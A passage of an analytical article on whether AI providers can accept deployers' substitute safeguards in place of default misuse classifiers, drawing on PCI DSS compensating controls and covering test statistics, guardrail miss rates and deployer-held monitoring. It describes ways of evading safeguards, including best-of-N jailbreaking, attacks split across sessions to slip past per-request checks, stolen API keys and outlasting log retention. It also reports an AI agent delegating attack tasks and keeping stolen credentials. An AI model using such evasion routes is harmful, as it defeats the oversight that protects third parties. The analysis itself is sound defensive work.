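| Compensating controls | hardware token and password at the jump host; firewall blocks all other routes; logs, session recordings and alerts | complex passwords; lockout after repeated wrong guesses |
| Objective | a stolen password alone doesn't give access, as with the original | the original stops interception, but the substitute stops guessing |
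| Added risk | a mistaken firewall change could reopen a route without a token | anyone listening on the network can read and reuse a password |
| Validation | try to reach the platform directly, and through the jump host without a token | a test of the lockout reveals nothing about interception |
| Maintenance | review firewall rules and alert on changes | the password rules could work perfectly for years without closing the gap |

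The password rules fail as a compensating control for two reasons. A complex password is as easy to read in transit as a simple one, so the rules don't meet the objective. The standard already required them, so they also aren't above and beyond it. The second failure is easier to spot, because an assessor can look up what the standard requires without working out how an attack would proceed.

The jump host passes because of two of its five parts. The token means a stolen password isn't enough to get in, and the firewall stops anyone from bypassing the token. FAIR Institute points out that the logs, session recordings and alerts don't prevent unauthorised access. They help someone notice it sooner, so they address the added risk rather than the original objective. A company that offered only these three would have real security measures but no substitute for the second factor. The logs may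 not even count as "above and beyond", since PCI DSS already requires companies to log and monitor all access to card data.

### When a company chooses another method

Some companies could meet a requirement but believe they have a better way to achieve its purpose. Since version 4.0, they have been able to use the *customized approach*, even if no constraint prevents them from meeting the requirement. For most requirements, the Council has written a "Customized Approach Objective," which the company must meet instead of the requirement's exact terms.

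The June 2026 guidance also includes an example of this. PCI DSS requires users to log in again after 15 minutes of inactivity, so that an intruder can't use an unattended computer. In the example, staff control a system by voice. The system checks that each command comes from the person who logged in, and it closes the session when that person scans a badge to leave. It doesn't detect idle sessions, so the company fails the requirement as written. But the company argues that the ordinary rule would give an intruder up to 15 minutes, while its own system would give them none. This is a strong argument about unattended computers, at least if an intruder can't imitate or play back the user's voice.

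The company must support such an argument with a *targeted risk analysis*, which compares the risk under the new control with the risk under the original requirement. In the Council's template, the company states what "mischief" the requirement was meant to prevent, then whether the new control changes the likelihood or impact of that mischief. In the voiceprint example, the company claims a lower likelihood and no reduction in impact. The company must also test the control, record the methods and results in a document called a controls matrix, and keep collecting evidence that the control works. Senior management must approve the documents, and the company must repeat the analysis at least every 12 months.

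The assessor also has to devise suitable tests for a control that a company has just invented, and then carry them out. The Council supplies testing procedures for ordinary requirements, but it can't do so for a new control.

The Council sets a slightly higher bar for companies that choose another method than for those that have no choice. It expects customized controls to "meet or exceed" the security of the original, while a compensating control need only provide a similar level of defence. This seems fair, because nobody has to accept a weaker alternative from a company that is free to follow the rule.

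Some requirements aren't eligible for the customized approach, and a company that assesses itself by questionnaire can't use it unless it brings in an assessor. A company also can't use a compensating control to make up for a weak customized one. Holloway explained that it makes little sense to design your own control and then a second one because the first doesn't meet the objective. But a company may use different approaches for different systems. It could install standard anti-malware software on most machines, use a compensating control on a type of server that can't run it, and use its own new detection method elsewhere, with separate documents for each.

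Holloway also told the PCI Security Standards Council's blog that the customized approach is not a workaround, or a way to rescue a company that discovers during its assessment that it has missed a requirement. The Council intends it for "risk-mature" organisations, which have people trained to analyse complex technical risks and routinely monitor those risks. This is partly a judgement about the applicant, like the vetting in trusted access programmes, but the applicant still has to prove that the control works.

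### Why the designer can't be the judge

A QSA who helped design or implement a customized control may not write the tests for it, assess it or help anyone else assess it. The Council's 2026 guidance applies the same principle to compensating controls.

The main reason is that people tend to test for problems they have already thought of. Designers who overlooked a second route into the payment platform probably won't test it. The risk is greatest under the customized approach, where the assessor decides what to test. Designers who find a fault also have to tell a client that their own advice was wrong. Forvis Mazars, which performs these assessments, advises companies in *PCI DSS* (2026) to separate the two roles before work begins.

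An independent assessor can still work with the company before the assessment ends. The Council expects the assessor and the company to agree that a customized control meets its objective, and the company should understand how the assessor will test it. Independence can be hard to maintain in practice. SecureTrust's assessor writes compensating-control worksheets together with the client, and reports that some assessors write them alone. An assessor can document how a control works without designing it, but one who fills in a weak explanation may end up judging their own argument.

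Holloway also cautions that a company needing its assessor's help to design a customized control may not be able to maintain it after the assessor leaves.

The PCI Security Standards Council (2012) explained that it doesn't approve individual controls because it isn't on site and can't review the whole security environment, so the QSA must judge whether a control is sufficient. According to Tripwire, a merchant's acquirer has the final say and may reject a control that the QSA accepted. HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme used widely in health care, is more centralised. Under its *Alternate Controls*, a company submits a risk analysis and HITRUST convenes a committee. A committee can treat similar requests alike, but it can't see whether the control exists, as an assessor on site can. A provider that reviews deployers' written applications has the same advantage and the same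 limitation.

### What NIST and HIPAA ask for

The US standards agency NIST uses the same term more loosely. Its glossary defines *compensating controls* as controls that replace those in a baseline and "provide equivalent or comparable protection". NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B) sets the baselines, using controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue. It has one security baseline each for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, plus a privacy baseline for all of them.

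NIST expects organisations to tailor these baselines. An organisation can drop a control that doesn't apply, such as a rule for wireless networks in a building that has none. This is called scoping, and the organisation needs no substitute because the risk doesn't exist. If the risk exists but the organisation can't use the baseline control, it may choose a compensating control, preferably from NIST's own catalogue. It must explain why it couldn't use the original and how the substitute provides equivalent protection, then assess and accept the risk of using it.

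Distinguishing scoping from compensating would help a provider decide what evidence to ask a deployer for. If the deployer says a safeguard is irrelevant to its product (scoping), the provider needs evidence about the product and its users. If the deployer says another control does the same job (compensating), the provider needs evidence about that control.

NIST's rule lets the organisation accept the remaining risk. That is reasonable when the organisation would suffer most of the damage, but a deployer can't accept a risk on behalf of a stranger its users might harm.

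The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives organisations even more discretion. It labels each of its detailed specifications "required" or "addressable". Under 45 CFR 164.306(d)(3), an organisation must assess whether each addressable measure is reasonable and appropriate in its environment, taking into account how much the measure would help protect electronic health information. If it is, the organisation must implement it. If it isn't, the organisation must document why and, if an equivalent alternative is reasonable and appropriate, implement that instead.

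The organisation has to do the assessment and act on it, so "addressable" doesn't mean optional. But the organisation can lawfully end up with neither the original measure nor a substitute. PCI DSS doesn't allow that, because an applicable requirement with no adequate control is "not in place".

FAIR Institute also cites New York's cybersecurity regulation, which lets a company's chief information security officer (CISO) approve an alternative to multi-factor authentication in writing. The main differences are:

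| Rule | When an alternative is allowed | How good it must be | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, compensating control | a documented constraint prevents compliance | similar level of defence, above and beyond other requirements | the assessor, subject to the acquirer |
| PCI DSS, customized approach | the company prefers another method | meets the objective and is at least as secure | the assessor, using tests devised for the control |
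| NIST SP 800-53B | the organisation can't use the baseline control | equivalent or comparable protection | the organisation |
| HIPAA, addressable specification | the specification isn't reasonable and appropriate | equivalent, if that is reasonable and appropriate | the organisation |
| New York, multi-factor authentication | the CISO approves it in writing | reasonably equivalent or more secure | the company's CISO |

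PCI DSS is the most useful model for AI providers because someone other than the applicant judges the control. It is also the closest match to their situation in who bears the harm, since much of the damage falls on cardholders and their banks when a shop leaks card numbers.

### Can the worksheet become paperwork?

Practitioners have several complaints about compensating controls. O'Reilly's *The Art of Compensating Control*, a chapter from a handbook on PCI compliance, says these controls often look like a "mythical compliance accelerator" that gets a company through its assessment cheaply. It also warns that verdicts can vary greatly from one Qualified Security Assessor to another, and that a control accepted today may not pass next year. Tripwire says that analysing the gap between the original control and its substitute can cost more than fixing the original problem.

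FAIR Institute criticizes the reasoning that the forms call for. The Council's risk analysis template has three boxes for whether the mischief is more likely, equally likely or less likely. In the jump-host example, two pages of careful description end with the sentence "Residual risk is assessed as Low." A reader can't tell how much protection the company lost or gained. FAIR Institute promotes its own method of quantifying risk, so it has an interest in finding such ratings inadequate. But it concedes that most arguments for equivalence don't need full quantification, and its complaint about the worksheet is still right. A low residual risk doesn't show that the substitute is as good as the original, because the risk might have been even lower with the original.

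A well-documented control may also work only around the time of the assessment. *Compliance Cautions* (2020), a study of three compliance standards including PCI DSS, observed that many organisations carry out compliance actions only before a pending audit. The FAIR Institute makes the related point that a control that looks stronger on paper may protect less than one whose failures somebody notices and repairs.

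In its 2026 guidance, the Council responds to some of these complaints by asking for better documents. A company should show clearly how its control meets the objective and addresses the risk, without relying on "undocumented context". If the documents are incomplete, the assessor may be unable to confirm that the control is in place and working. Forvis Mazars concludes that a well-designed, fully operating control can still put an assessment at risk if the company describes it badly.

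This detail makes a company's claims easier to test, though it may seem like more of the bureaucracy that practitioners complain about. If a company writes only that it has "enhanced logging", an assessor can find some logs and move on. But if the document says which events the company logs, who reads the alerts and what they do next, the assessor can trigger an alert and see whether anyone responds. Detailed documents also help next year's assessor notice if the control has changed. According to FAIR Institute, under the guidance the company and the assessor check every year whether a compensating control is still necessary and still works.

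Better documents don't settle how close a control must come to count as "similar", and the Council leaves that to the assessor. Relying on the assessor's judgment is tolerable for the jump host, because the assessor can try to log in without a token, and a single success would disprove the company's claim. It would work less well for an AI content filter, which lets some harmful requests through even when it works as designed. Testing a deployer's filter with one harmful request therefore can't prove whether it is as good as the provider's.

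## How can a provider tell whether a substitute reduces risk as much as the default?

Since no content filter or vetting scheme stops everything, a provider has to compare how much harm gets through with the default and with the substitute. The quantity to compare is the *residual risk*, the expected harm that remains after all controls have acted. For a single threat, it is:

residual risk = harmful attempts × miss rate × severity

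Attempts are the harmful requests in a given volume of traffic. The miss rate is the share of attempts that get past every control, and severity is the average harm from those that do. A threat is a particular kind of person using a particular route to cause a particular harm, such as a thief who uses a stolen API key to write ransomware. Adding up the results for all threats gives the total.

A substitute can reduce any of these factors. A filter lowers the miss rate, while vetting lowers the number of attempts. A product that gives users only finished patches lowers the severity, because a patch is less useful to an attacker than an exploit. So the residual risk could be lower for a deployer with no filter than for the general public with one.

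### Vetted staff and a stolen key

In an invented example, the public makes 100 harmful attempts in every million requests, and the default filter misses 5 of them. A deployer wants the filter off for its vetted staff, who make only one harmful attempt per million requests. Without the filter, that attempt succeeds. If every successful attempt does the same damage, the staff without a filter cause one-fifth as much damage per request as the public with one.

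Then someone steals the team's API key and sends 2,000 hostile requests. With no filter, all of them get through, whereas the default filter would have let through 100.

| Threat | Harmful attempts | Get through with the default filter | Get through without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, per million requests | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Vetted staff, per million requests | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Thief with the staff's key | 2,000 | 100 | 2,000 |

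Vetting worked well against misuse by staff but gave no protection against the thief. If *p* is the chance of such a theft during each million requests, the team lets through an average of 1 + 2,000*p* harmful requests per million, which exceeds the public's 5 whenever *p* is above 1 in 500. Phishing-resistant logins and short-lived keys lower *p*. An alarm that closed the account after 100 hostile requests would match the filter against this thief but would not stop an isolated bad request from an employee.

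The provider has to check that the substitute reduces risk as much as the default for each threat separately. Total risk is what matters in the end, but the number of attempts and the chance of theft are usually guesses. It's therefore risky to let a large gain on one threat make up for a loss on another, because the provider could be accepting a known loss in return for a guessed gain.

The answer also depends on the baseline. One harmful request per million is lower than the public's 5, but it is 20 times what the same staff would get through with the filter on. Comparing the team with the public shows whether it is more dangerous than the provider's ordinary customers. To find out whether the deployer has made up for the missing filter, the provider should compare the same staff with and without the relaxation. Staff vetting that the deployer already had doesn't count in that second comparison,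 because it is present in both cases.

Providers seldom publish how many harmful attempts vetted users make, but a mistake at Anthropic allows a rough estimate. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. Anthropic later had a model review every human message, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to test it. The remaining 62 amount to about one flagged transcript for every two million exchanges.

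This suggests that harmful attempts can be very rare in a group like this, but it's little evidence of how well the vetting worked. Anthropic conceded that many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about, and perhaps none of those attackers applied. The count also includes only what the reviewing model flagged, and a flag doesn't prove bad intent.

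### How many test cases does a comparison need?

If the deployer offers its own filter, the provider can run the same set of harmful requests through both filters and compare their miss rates. If it treats the filters as equivalent whenever the difference isn't statistically significant, a worse substitute is more likely to pass when the test is small. For example, if the default misses 5 of 100 requests and the substitute misses 11, the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level, so the substitute would pass despite missing more than twice as many.

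A provider can use a *non-inferiority test*, which medical researchers use to compare a new drug with an established one. The provider chooses a margin, the largest increase in the miss rate that it would accept. The substitute passes only if the results rule out an increase that large, so inconclusive results are not enough.

Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points. The provider accepts a 2.5% chance of passing a substitute that is really 2 points worse (a one-sided error rate of 2.5%). It also wants a 90% chance of passing one that is really as good as the default, which is the test's power. With separate cases for each filter, each needs about this many:

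n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true miss rates, d is the margin, and 1.96 and 1.28 are the standard values for those two error rates. If both true miss rates are 5%, n is 10.5 × 0.095 / 0.0004, or about 2,500 harmful test cases per control.

Suppose the default misses 125 of its 2,500 cases (5%) and the substitute misses 150 (6%). The observed difference is 1 percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval reaches about 2.3 points, so the substitute fails. It would pass with 138 misses.

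Halving the margin to 1 point requires four times as many cases, about 10,000. The provider can reduce that number by testing both filters on the same cases. If half of each filter's misses are cases the other also misses, about 5,250 cases are enough.

Statistics can't determine the margin. If the default misses 5% of harmful requests, a margin of two percentage points would let the substitute miss 7%, which is 40% more. That might be fine for crude insults and unacceptable for nerve agents. The provider should choose the margin because the deployer benefits from a wide one, and should choose it before anyone sees the results.

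A deployer may instead report a small test with no misses, such as 0 in 300 cases. That result shows only that the true miss rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence, because a filter that misses 1% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no misses. The 300-case test is therefore good evidence that the substitute does as well as a default known to miss 5% of cases, but almost no evidence that it does as well as one that misses 0.1%.

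The test cases also have to be different enough to count separately. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test set of 10,000 examples, made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions the company classed as harmful. Anthropic's classifiers blocked 99.7% of the examples. This is a useful test of whether the jailbreak techniques work, but a classifier that recognises a question's topic may block every version of it, in which case the test is closer to 25 separate cases than to 10,000.

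The provider also needs the filter's false alarm rate on legitimate traffic, because a filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. The false alarm rate is especially important because the deployer probably asked for the relaxation to get rid of false alarms and has a reason to choose a lenient filter.

### What published comparisons have found

*Poly-Guard* (2025) has the right design for comparing a provider's filter with a deployer's. It tested 19 guardrails on the same data. They included hosted services from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, and models that a deployer can run itself, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. It measured recall (100% minus the miss rate), the false alarm rate, and F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are harmful.

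Many hosted guardrails return a verdict without a score, so *Poly-Guard* couldn't compare them across a range of thresholds. A guardrail that misses more and raises fewer false alarms isn't necessarily worse, since its owner may have chosen a looser threshold. A provider can avoid this problem because it has its own filter's scores. It could adjust its filter to match the substitute's false alarm rate on the deployer's legitimate traffic, then compare what each one misses.

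Some guardrails that deployers commonly use miss a lot of harmful content. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, the dedicated safety models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items, respectively. The four dedicated models in the study raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, which wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average. The dedicated models were also better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right.

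A deployer could honestly present such a guardrail as an improvement, because it blocks less legitimate work and its scores are more reliable. But if Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the public's 100 harmful attempts in the invented example, 34 or 35 would get through instead of 5. The benchmark's items differ from any particular deployer's traffic, so the real miss rate could be much lower or higher. A low false alarm rate can be misleading for general-purpose models too. OLMo-2-7B, which raised few false alarms, let through a statement without slurs that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

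A guardrail may also work well on some harms but not on the ones the deployer needs it to catch. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared Llama Guard with Llama 4, a general-purpose model from the same family, using the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard often let through targeted insults and some nudity, even though the policy explicitly defined both. Llama 4 followed the policy on insults. So a deployer can't assume that a safety model will enforce a new rule just because the rule is in its instructions. Before running thousands of cases, the provider could ask whether the guardrail's makers trained it on the category that the deployer wants to relax.

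### Attackers who try again

A fixed test set measures how a filter handles requests written in advance, but an attacker who gets blocked can reword the request. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give about an even chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so a filter that recognises the topic may stop all 14, while an attacker who learns from each block may need only a few.

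Anthropic's results show that a high test score doesn't guarantee security against a persistent attacker. In addition to the 99.7% figure, its new classifiers blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had succeeded in earlier testing, up from 93.1% for the previous system. Red-teamers still found several methods that worked, although most made the model's answers much worse.

In an earlier public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model with an older set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. A miss rate doesn't capture this kind of protection, which stopped almost everyone but not a skilled person with about a week to work on it.

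Fixed tests can also make a control look worse than it is. The new classifiers blocked only 64.6% of WMDP and 72.3% of VCT, two tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but 100% of the material from Anthropic's own trial on planning an attack. Anthropic hadn't expected them to block all of WMDP and VCT, because the tests' makers left out the most dangerous questions. A deployer whose filter blocks 80% of WMDP therefore hasn't shown that its filter is better than Anthropic's, since it may just block more harmless biology.

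For severe harms, the provider could give equally skilled red-teamers the same time and feedback against each control, then compare how many find a method that works across many questions and how long they take. This is expensive with people, but automation may make it cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties it ran on its biological classifiers between April and September 2026. In October it declared that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding the bounty hunters' combined findings. A provider with such a system could also run it against a deployer's filter.

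A test result showing that a substitute matches the default would soon go out of date. The provider sees attacks on all its customers and can keep retraining its filter, while the deployer sees only the attacks on itself, so the substitute could be well behind within months. In a 2025 report, Anthropic described training a new classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of a red-teaming dataset. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, although false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, but testing and deployment took longer.

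### When two controls fail together

A deployer without one strong substitute may offer several weaker ones and multiply their miss rates to estimate the combined rate. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. But if the filters share half their failures, about 5% get past both, so adding the second filter halves the number that get through instead of cutting it by 90% as the deployer expected.

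This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event or weakness defeats several controls at once. Two filters may share training data, or both may perform poorly in Polish or miss requests split across several messages. The provider can measure this overlap by sending the same harmful cases through both filters and counting how many both miss. It shouldn't infer the overlap from the filters' names. Llama Guard and Llama 4 come from the same family, yet they disagreed on a large share of the insults and nudity in the Bluesky study.

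In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic observed that many of the jailbreaks people had found for its classifiers exploited overlapping weaknesses. Anthropic saw this as good news because fixing one weakness may also stop undiscovered attacks. But it also means that if a deployer puts two similar filters in a row, one jailbreak may get past both.

Even a careful test of filters won't reveal a cause outside them that can make several safeguards fail together. A stolen key, for example, defeats background checks, staff training and a signed acceptable-use policy. Constantin reports that in the contractor case, a flag meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic. Someone who had multiplied the chance of a failed block by the chance of a failed log would have underestimated the risk of both failing together.

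### How chemical plants and aircraft designers show equivalence

Chemical engineers have a stricter way to count controls. In *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body in the United States, explains how to estimate the risk of an accident such as a tank overflowing. The engineer starts with how often the triggering event occurs and multiplies it by the chance that each protective layer fails. This is the same calculation as attempts times miss rate. But a layer gets credit as an *independent protection layer* only if it meets three criteria:

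- It is effective, so it can prevent the accident by itself when it works as designed.
- It is independent of the triggering event and of every other layer that gets credit.
- It is auditable, so someone can check by testing or from records that it works as well as the engineer assumed.

Suppose one sensor controls the pump that fills a tank and also sets off the high-level alarm. If the sensor sticks, the pump keeps running and the alarm stays silent, so the alarm doesn't count as protection against that accident. It might still count as protection against an overflow that starts with a stuck valve.

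A provider could apply the same reasoning to a deployer that runs a hacking agent for authorised security tests:

| Substitute control | Against a dishonest employee | Against a thief with a stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | no credit, because this employee has already passed them | no credit |
| Keys that work only from the company network | no credit | credit, unless the thief is already inside the network |
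| A list of permitted targets, enforced outside the model | credit for attacks that the agent carries out | credit, unless the key also lets the thief change the list |
| A colleague approves each output before release | credit, if the employee can't skip the step | credit, if calls made with the key can't skip it |

Background checks reduce how often a dishonest employee gets hired, so the deployer can count them when estimating the number of attempts. Under the engineer's rule, the deployer can't count them again as a barrier against an employee who got past them.

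US aircraft certification has a rule that is closer to an equivalence test. Under 14 CFR 21.21, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve a design that does not meet a specific airworthiness provision if it finds that the shortfall is "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". The FAA makes this finding after the applicant argues for it. For example, the FAA has accepted lit symbols in place of the required word EXIT because both show passengers the way out.

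The rule requires compensation for the specific provision that the design doesn't meet. An unusually strong wing can't make up for an exit that passengers can't find, even if the plane is safer than average overall. Engineers can test whether passengers recognise a sign, or work out what happens when a part fails, before anyone flies in the plane, so the decision doesn't require crash statistics. AI providers have a harder job than aircraft engineers because some users spend weeks deliberately looking for ways around a safeguard.

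### The clause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once committed to a test of this kind in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. To give trusted users a version of a model with reduced safeguards, the company had to establish criteria for when this was appropriate and show that "an alternative set of controls will provide equivalent levels of assurance". It suggested that user vetting, secure access controls, monitoring, log retention and incident response might together be enough. The clause was part of the ASL-3 standard, which Anthropic applied to models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction.

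The safeguards report from the same month had to explain how Anthropic met this condition. For the trusted-user clause, Anthropic cited a short passage stating that some users with legitimate business needs could use models without the classifiers' restrictions, and that it vetted those users manually. Elsewhere in the report, it considered whether someone might exploit an exemption by getting approved or by stealing an approved customer's key. It judged this unlikely, citing obstacles that included monitoring of exempt customers and searches for leaked keys. It published no comparison with the protection the classifiers would have given. The public report is redacted, so the internal version may include more analysis.

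The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), doesn't contain the clause. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed it as the latest version. It retains only a mention of "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" among the protections that Anthropic plans to maintain or improve.

The change was part of a wider rewrite in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy originally matched levels of capability with required safeguards. Anthropic now says that a specific list of controls is "overly rigid" for future models, and that it prefers to set out what sort of argument a developer should make about risk. That is a reasonable objection to fixed lists, but it doesn't fit the trusted-user clause very well, because the clause let Anthropic choose the controls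 as long as it argued that they would be as good as the default.

The new policy still uses something close to residual risk. Anthropic must publish regular risk reports that analyse the risk left over from each threat after its safeguards. Exempt users contribute to that total, which matters more to the public than whether one group has the same protection as another. But each exemption adds only a little to a low total, so a provider could grant a great many without any single one looking important, and without ever having to check whether the exempt users' controls make up for the missing classifiers.

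### Harms that are too rare to count

A serious objection to this arithmetic is that nobody has a count of biological attacks planned with AI, so nobody can estimate how often vetted users will attempt one or how much damage it would do. In 2025, Anthropic declined to set a numerical target for its safeguards because it had no solid real-world statistics to base one on. Instead, it looked for the most likely paths to harm and tried to put significant obstacles in each.

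The objection is weaker when a deployer wants to replace one filter with another. If both filters face the same users and the same threat, the number of attempts and the severity of the harm are the same for both, so the provider only needs to compare their miss rates. It can study those by having red-teamers test both filters, without waiting for a real attack.

The objection is much stronger against vetting. If a deployer replaces a filter that misses 5% of harmful attempts with vetting, attempts have to fall to a twentieth of their former level just to keep the risk the same. For a catastrophic harm, nobody can measure whether they have. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that one large life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's classifiers. If 10,000 exempt users went a full year without an attempt, and somebody would have noticed one, this would show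 only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 make an attempt each year, at 95% confidence. That would still allow about three attempts a year to build a biological weapon, which is far too many.

Evidence about how a system is built can sometimes replace the missing rates. For example, a provider can check whether a stolen key works from outside the company, or whether an agent can reach a computer that isn't on its list. If the design completely blocks a route to misuse, the provider doesn't need to know how many people would have tried it. Anthropic relies partly on such evidence for Claude Gov, a product for US government users with Secret or Top Secret clearances. It is willing to offer Claude Gov without classifiers to any number of authorised users. These users can reach the model only through isolated, government-accredited networks, from locations that meet the government's security standards,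 so a thief on the open internet can't use a stolen login.

These networks do much less to stop a cleared employee from misusing the model. Against that threat, Anthropic depends on the government's vetting, which reduces the number of attempts by an unknown amount. Anthropic notes that millions of people hold such clearances. So Anthropic has strong structural evidence that the arrangement protects against theft, but relies mostly on trust when it comes to misuse by insiders.

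A provider should therefore accept structural evidence as proof of equivalence only for a path that the structure closes. If the structure only makes a path harder, the relaxation might still be worth granting, but the provider should record that it is accepting extra risk. Anthropic's judgement about exploited exemptions has become a little more cautious. In February 2026 it called them "unlikely, though not implausible", and said it expected to grant more exemptions. It had also begun to exempt only those employees of large organisations who could show a need, instead of the whole organisation. The rate of account theft is unknown, but this change leaves fewer accounts worth stealing.

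Structural claims are easy to test. A description of the contractor platform would probably have mentioned classifiers and logs, but both were off for 11 months. Sending one prompt that the classifiers should have blocked, then checking the logs for it, would have exposed the problem on the first day.

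## Can the deployer take over the monitoring?

Looking for a test prompt in the logs works only if somebody keeps them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often ask providers not to, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each designed a system that lets such customers store the records themselves. In both systems, the provider or its cloud partner still runs the software that checks for misuse. The deployer stores the records and handles at least part of the response, so how well the monitoring works depends heavily on who receives an alert and what that person can do about it.

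### Misuse that no single request reveals

Under ordinary zero data retention, classifiers check each request as it arrives, and the provider then discards the text. These checks can stop a plainly harmful request, but an attacker can split the work into steps that each look innocent. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.

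AI agents can spread an attack across multiple agents and sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, reported in Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

A provider that discards the text can still detect some attacks. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention. These could reveal *best-of-N jailbreaking*, which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If the classifiers catch most of the variations, the account builds up a long run of flags, which the provider can count without the text. But an attack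 split across many requests may produce no flags. To find it, software has to compare the contents of those requests, so someone has to keep them.

Even then, a pattern of requests doesn't prove that an account belongs to an attacker. Suppose a provider has 100,000 honest accounts and 10 attackers. Every attacker asks about software weaknesses, remote access and detection tools, and 2% of honest accounts ask about each topic. An alarm on one topic would flag 2,000 honest accounts and the 10 attackers, so about one alarm in 200 would be real. An alarm on all three would be more accurate, because few honest accounts would ask about all three by chance. But if 500 honest accounts belong to security staff who ask about all three at work, only about one alarm in 50 would be real. An employer that knows which tests it has authorised could clear the false alarms much faster than the provider could.

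It isn't clear how long anyone needs to keep the records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic chose to keep its own records for 30 days without arguing that detection requires exactly 30. An attacker who waits longer than the retention period between steps could escape the comparison.

### From 30-day retention to customer storage

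On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its "covered models", which are its Mythos-class models and any later ones it considers similarly capable. They include Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. The rule affected only organisations with zero data retention, since Anthropic already kept other customers' conversations.

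By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could look at it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt similar rules. But it called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

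Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that enterprises generally understood this reasoning, but that many found it difficult to use models with data retention. A company that lets a new vendor hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers, update contracts, and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Other rules restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. According to Help Net Security, these customers objected to who did the review, not to the review itself.

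On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering zero data retention. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the announcement as Anthropic backing away after pushback from enterprises. Competition may have affected the timing, but Anthropic can't have designed EFS in the 13 days after OpenAI's preview, because it worked with more than 100 customers, and a group of large banks spent months on who should hold the data and when a person could look at it.

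### How the two designs work

Suppose a bank uses Claude with every EFS option turned on. Records of its prompts and Claude's answers go to the bank's own cloud storage, under the bank's encryption keys, access rules and audit log. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated software then scans a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database.

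When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team can collect the case from its storage or through an API and feed it into the system that handles its other security alerts. The team then investigates and decides what to do. Anthropic says EFS requires no review by its own employees.

Customers opt in separately to storing their own data, using their own keys and having fully automated review. A customer could therefore store its own data and presumably still let Anthropic's reviewers look at flagged conversations.

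OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, except that OpenAI learns the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff don't see the content, even after a flag. The customer can investigate using its own records, and can share some of them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

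| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic's EFS, all options on | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
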